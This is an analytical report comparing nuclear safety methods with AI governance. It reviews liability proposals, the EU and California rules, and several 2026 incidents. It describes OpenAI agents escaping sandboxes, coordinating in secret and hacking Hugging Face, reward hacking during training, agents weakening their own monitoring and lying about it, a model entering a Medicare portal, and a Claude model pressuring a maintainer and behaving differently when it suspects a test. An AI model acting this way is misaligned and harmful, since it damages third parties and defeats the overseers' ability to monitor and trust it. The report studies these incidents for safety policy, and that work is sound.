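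*Invisible Risk* (Saarinen, 2026) uses Chernobyl to argue for mandatory incident reporting and independent oversight of AI. These recommendations are sensible, but one disaster is weak support for them. Chernobyl shows what can happen when officials keep earlier accidents secret, but it doesn't show how much a reporting law would reduce the risk.

### Strict liability with insurance

Another way to make developers careful is to make them pay for disasters. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that frontier developers carry strict, exclusive and limited liability, as nuclear operators do. Victims would not have to prove negligence (strict), the developer alone would be liable (exclusive), and the law would cap the amount (limited). Developers would have to buy insurance, because a company has little reason to worry about claims beyond what its assets can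 cover. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor their clients, advise them on preventing losses and press for stricter rules.

This proposal can start without an accurate failure rate. Insurers had almost no record of reactor accidents either when Congress set up the American nuclear liability system through the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. But a court must be able to trace the harm to a particular developer. Tracing harm to its source is fairly simple when a reactor releases radioactivity, but much harder when criminals modify a freely downloadable model and use it with several other tools.

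*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the American cap on nuclear liability does not limit the damage itself. If the law capped an AI developer's liability at $10 billion and a disaster cost $100 billion, the public would bear the other $90 billion. Insurers might refuse to cover the risk without a cap, but a developer with capped liability would have too little incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Liability therefore can't replace safety rules.

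Existing law may already require some safety precautions from AI developers. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about tugboats without working radio receivers. Few tugs carried them, but Judge Learned Hand, who later proposed the negligence formula, still held the owner responsible because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that skipped a cheap and effective precaution might be liable even if its competitors skipped it too.

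### The case against the analogy

Critics argue that these proposals copy the procedures of nuclear safety without the conditions that made them useful. A reactor has one main purpose, stays in one place and obeys well-understood physics. A general-purpose AI model can write advertisements, operate computers or advise a criminal, and its developers can't list everything it might do. Companies update models within months, and anyone with a copy of a model's files can run it. Experts disagree about whether and how AI could cause a catastrophe. Under these conditions, a risk calculation could seem more precise than it is, and a company could use it to justify a decision it had already made.

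*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest article in AI Frontiers, adds that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, a scarce material that governments can control. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them to China, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. This is a strong objection to an international system for preventing the spread of AI. It matters less for reactor and aircraft safety methods, because they are meant to make a known operator more careful. The article also recommends the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration as models.

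Their recommendation suggests the best reply, which is that the same regulatory function can work for very different technologies. An accident investigator needs technical staff, access to records and independence from the company, none of which depends on reactor physics. Aircraft and drugs have almost nothing in common, yet regulators of both can demand evidence before a product reaches the public.

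In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, also disputes the idea that nuclear technology came with clear boundaries. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreements about where peaceful use ended, and governments had to negotiate the answer. They may be able to negotiate a similar boundary for AI, but it would be a political agreement and would not supply the missing failure data.

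Hatz defends the analogy differently, arguing that it can be useful even when a nuclear policy would not work for AI, because we learn something by finding out why. That is true, but her argument makes the analogy almost impossible to refute, since both successful and failed transfers would count in its favour. It is better to judge each method by whether AI meets the conditions that method requires.

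Kroll and colleagues challenge the critics' premise that AI is too new for traditional safety engineering. They list six lessons that computing has not learned:

- Organisations underestimate risks.
- Incentives reward growth over safety.
- Constant haste uses up safety margins.
- Staff hide bad news.
- Safe components do not guarantee a safe system.
- Designers leave operators to take the blame.

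Some of the best examples come from outside the usual list of disasters. Silicon Valley Bank changed the assumptions in its risk model after an internal test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates rose. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. The car's designers had relied on a person to stay alert while a machine did nearly all the driving, and people are bad at staying alert in that role. Companies that put a "human in the loop" to approve an AI system's decisions may be making the same mistake.

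Kroll and colleagues are also wary of some of the remedies. They describe audits and documentation that focus on the model alone as rituals whose effect on safety nobody has validated. They also report that, in experiments, appointing a devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues know the dissent is insincere. A company could therefore adopt every method in this section and still ignore what its reviewers found.

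Their approach has two weaknesses. They start from failures, as accident inquiries do, so they can't show how often the same habits are harmless. They also decline to discuss hypothetical future AI, so they leave out the possibility that AI may actively find ways around the rules meant to contain it, which is what most distinguishes it from a reactor. Their lessons apply to the companies that build AI, but we also need methods for systems that behave differently when observed.

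### What law and company policy required by late 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Act presumes a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define the term and that experts don't agree on what it means.

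California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

| Method | European Union | California |
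|---|---|---|
| Numerical risk thresholds | No official limit; under the Code, companies define their own risk levels | No official limit; companies publish their own thresholds |
| PRA | The Code asks for risk modelling and estimates but leaves the method open | Companies must assess catastrophic risk by a method they choose |
| Safety case | Not by name; the Code asks for a written justification that the risks are acceptable | No |
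| Outside audit | The Code asks for outside evaluators, with exceptions | No, but companies must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Incident reporting | Yes; the Code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | No | No |

The Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability but abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. A separate EU directive extends strict liability for defective products to software from 9 December 2026. It covers harm to individuals and does not require developers to insure against a catastrophe.

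Some companies have promised more than the law requires. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and sets out a procedure for external review. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not used it.

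## AI risk assessments and warnings compared with the incidents of 2026

By December 2026 the AI industry had a short record of its own to compare with what forecasters and developers had expected. The dates given in some forecasts had passed. AI agents, which are systems that work through a task by themselves using tools such as a web browser, had broken into computers that were not part of their tests. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had also dismissed three safety researchers in a public dispute.

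### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the first 38 questions to be resolved, out of 172. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four questions about AI.

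| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress. The superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four outcomes at about one in 32,000 if the outcomes were independent, but faster progress in AI generally would raise all the scores together. The results are therefore better evidence of one large misjudgement than of four separate ones.

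The specialists came closer, but perhaps because specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field rather than because they understood more. Specialists also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and there they were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

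The four AI questions were about what models could do. Forecasting harm also requires judging what developers will let the models do, whether the safeguards will work, and how soon anyone will notice if they don't. The tournament also included questions about catastrophes, but most of those were about outcomes decades away. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and how high they rated the long-term risks, so the scores so far are little help in deciding whom to believe about a catastrophe.

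### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment.

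About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages on an internal service that supplied them with software. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They reached the internet through previously unknown flaws and used login details that people had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code.

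The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these 198. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they had read a published description of the test and inferred that an automatic grader would check how they got each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

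Training may have encouraged this. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received a high score. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and OpenAI found that such cheating became more common during a training run for the unreleased research model that did most of the hacking.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, after an alert about a separate intrusion into its own systems, and told the public on 21 July.

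OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at the company investigating, within limits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period excluded both the earlier warnings and the later intrusion into OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers say that, except where they note it, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions.

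They also had too little time to read the transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on analyses by OpenAI's own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the attack. One of these analyses did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation* argued that OpenAI should give investigators the access and independence that US transport accident investigators have. That is a fair standard, given that the first international report on Chernobyl contained errors because it depended on Soviet officials.

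### What the safety assessments had said

OpenAI published its safety assessment, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), on 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. It reports that in testing the models "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". It adds that they were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user had asked for, though "absolute rates remain low". OpenAI's technical report on the break-in, published seven weeks later, concluded that autonomous agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments".

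The two statements do not strictly contradict each other. The first is about models OpenAI was releasing, while the unreleased model did most of the hacking. The agents also achieved far more by sharing discoveries than any could have alone. The system card did warn that its tests showed only a lower bound on what the models could do. But it would have given readers the wrong idea of what OpenAI's models might do inside OpenAI.

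The system card's predictions were more reliable for common behaviour. OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the new model and predicted that about 8.6 in 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment. When it checked this method on the previous model, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rarer behaviour. Reactor analysts were likewise more accurate about common faults, such as failed pumps, than about rare combinations of faults.

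An outside assessment was no better at predicting the break-in. On 26 June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on METR's tests more often than any other public model it had assessed in the same way. The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete on half its attempts, measured by how long they take a human. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

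METR nevertheless took the visible misbehaviour as "a reassuring sign about OpenAI’s ability to catch" something worse. On the same day, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the internal software service. METR's inference was reasonable for activity that OpenAI was monitoring, but OpenAI was not running its monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests.

METR had done better earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it robust against efforts to remove it. METR expected the risk to grow within months. The July agents do not quite fit the definition, since OpenAI had started them itself,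 but they worked together for days without its knowledge. METR was right about the direction of the risk, but it gave no probability, so nobody can say how well calibrated its warning was.

Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had assumed something smaller, in which a few agents escaped separately and were looking for answer keys. She now considers the attack more than halfway to an AI takeover, judging by the agents' numbers, cooperation and deceptiveness. Nobody has a scale for measuring how close an incident is to a takeover, so her estimate is best read as a sign of how worried a well-informed person was. She also makes a forecast that is easier to check, which is that the leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027.

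### Alerts in May, June and July

The agents had been leaving each other notes since 12 May, when one of them lacked a file it needed for a training task. By 26 May, some had accessed the internet without permission. Around then, a team at OpenAI noticed both an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a security monitor raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the software service as a message board and a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

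A week later the agents' traffic knocked the service offline. This time investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI cut the service off, cancelled the stolen access and closed the known routes. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. This fits Barry Turner's theory that warnings fail when nobody puts scattered signs together. The theory explains the June decision less well, because the responders had found the message board and still let the run continue.

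Hindsight makes all these signs look clearer than they were. OpenAI has not published how many similar alarms its staff dealt with that spring, so we can't tell how much the one on 27 June stood out. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to excuse. By then OpenAI knew that something running in its test environment had taken over a shared system, and a longer pause would only have delayed the tests.

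OpenAI's technical report describes the break-in as "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". But none of the events it lists (impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents) was rare at OpenAI. More than a fifth of the ExploitGym tasks had never had a correct answer, the company valued persistence in its models, and the messages had begun two months before the break-in. Anthropic and Meta also said soon after the break-in that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

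OpenAI had acted on another warning that spring. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was instructed to post its results only on Slack. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them on a public website. OpenAI's tests had not covered this behavior. The company stopped using the model, wrote new tests based on the failure, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It reported no serious repeat in the following weeks.

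That response was sensible, but it protected the staff's everyday use of one model and left the hacking tests without the same monitoring. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the same day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some training, restricted access to the research model and rebuilt its sandboxes. It now requires automatic monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with tools, if that model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitors check the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favorable, because the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

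A new rule may matter more, because it puts the burden of proof back on the people who want to continue an activity. When the monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Similarly, on the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that flying was unsafe.

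AI agents can weaken the systems that monitor them. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

### The Medicare portal and the British test

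On 18 June, eight days before the agents took over OpenAI's software service, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model did reach non-public files.

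The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach two weeks after OpenAI's notice. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the delay. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that he called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

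The 84 days include the time OpenAI took to discover the breach and the time it took to tell anyone. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second. If OpenAI's staff knew about the breach in June, they had a serious reason to look harder at the alarm on the 27th. If they found it only while reviewing old records after the July attack, the main failure was in monitoring.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own in July. During a hacking test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. In its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, the institute says no harm resulted.

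The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards against hacking. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unconnected person, the model attacked just as often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so a developer who only asked about its principles would have learned little about how it would behave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

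### The dismissals and the California lawsuit

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. All three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press gave both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

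The reported dispute at OpenAI is about how the three researchers shared information. Their case differs from that of Roger Boisjoly, who argued against launching Challenger. Boisjoly had described a particular danger in writing, and an inquiry later established who had read his memo and what they did about it. A company can have good reasons to protect secrets, even from an evaluator it works with, but it can also use secrecy rules to get rid of critics. Determining which happened at OpenAI would require the investigation's findings and the messages themselves.

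The dismissals could weaken safety work whichever account is right. The three wrote that they feared the company's statements about the case had discouraged open disagreement. METR depends on employees who are willing to explain what they see, and it was already careful with the companies. In its spring report, METR admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions, partly to protect its working relationships.

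California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). In August, OpenAI had said that the break-in should never have happened, but that the agents had combined unknown flaws in an unusual situation. Its two August documents differ slightly on a point that could matter in court. The technical report says that early signals "could have" led to a faster response, while the shorter public account says they "should have". Both add that this is with the benefit of hindsight.

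Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on how precisely someone had to foresee it. After the events of May and June, OpenAI had good reason to expect that agents would escape the sandbox again. It had much less reason to expect hundreds of them to organise an attack on another company, which surprised even specialists like Cotra. Jurors will know the outcome, and in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment, people who knew the outcome were much more likely to find fault.

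### The low-risk rating for Claude Mythos 5.2

In November Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. Anthropic based this rating partly on a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, the model in the British incident. Help Net Security reported these results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

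A twelvefold fall is a large improvement if the model behaves the same way outside tests. But compared with other recent Claude models, it more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The UK institute found in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

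If the same share applied to a test with 1,000 scenarios, the model would have raised such a suspicion in all but 40. Even if it passed all 40, its failure rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. This is the worst case, because considering whether it is in a test may not change how a model acts. Mythos 5 attacked just as often when the institute told it the target was real. But that was an older model in one scenario, and nobody has shown that the same is true of the newer one.

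Anthropic's "low" rating is also hard to check afterwards. Like the soil engineers' "minimum" and "maximum", it means little without a probability. Rasmussen's estimate may have been wrong, but people could compare it with the accident record. Anthropic's rating would be easier to test if the company said how many serious incidents in a year would show it was wrong.

### Likenesses to the earlier accidents

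Warnings stopped at different points before the four accidents examined earlier, and each case has a partial match in the Hugging Face break-in.

| Earlier accident | What was similar in 2026 | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | News of earlier incidents did not reach people who needed it | Everyone worked for one company, and some responders had found the message board |
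| Challenger | Work continued after a warning because nobody had shown a need to stop | On-call staff made a routine decision; Thiokol's managers overruled engineers who had argued against launching |
| Chernobyl | The accident happened during a test | OpenAI published a detailed account within weeks; Soviet officials blamed the operators for years |
| Fukushima | A cheaper precaution was available: monitoring at OpenAI, watertight doors at TEPCO | TEPCO had almost three years and a calculation of the specific danger |

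The 2026 incidents are closer to the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 than to the accidents in the table. Nobody died and the known damage was limited, so they are precursors, which people can learn from before a disaster. But after a precursor in a reactor, engineers can identify a particular path to a melted core and estimate how many further failures it would take. Nobody can yet work out with the same confidence how a stolen password could lead to a catastrophe.

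Repairs also last longer in a reactor than in an AI system, because AI agents can search for ways around a fix. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about in early July, and its agents found new ones within days. A list of past failures therefore offers less protection for AI than for a reactor, and developers need ways to detect agents that are searching for new routes, even when nobody knows what those routes are.

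### Why the incidents give no accident rate

By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Calculating a rate from these cases would be a mistake.

To calculate an accident rate, we need to know how many accidents there were and how much activity produced them. The 19 cases include only what OpenAI noticed and chose to publish. A company that looks harder will find more cases, so it may appear more dangerous than one that does not look.

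AI also has no agreed equivalent of the reactor-year. The Hugging Face break-in could count as one incident in one series of tests, or as 700 failures among the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started, a rate somewhere between 1 and 7 per cent. Neither figure would be much use for prediction. The agents recruited one another, so counting them as 700 separate failures would repeat the mistake of counting Fukushima's three melted cores as independent accidents.

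The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had given its agents hacking tasks, some of them impossible, with safeguards turned off. It later found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise its systems in the same test. A rate from July would therefore be a poor guide to ordinary use, and OpenAI has since withdrawn the model that did most of the damage.

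Even with a good count of activity, if only one incident had occurred, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the incident rate would be about 220 times the lower end. Better records would narrow this range over time. METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such a log would be much more useful if companies also recorded how many agents they ran, for how long and with which safeguards, including all runs in which nothing went wrong.
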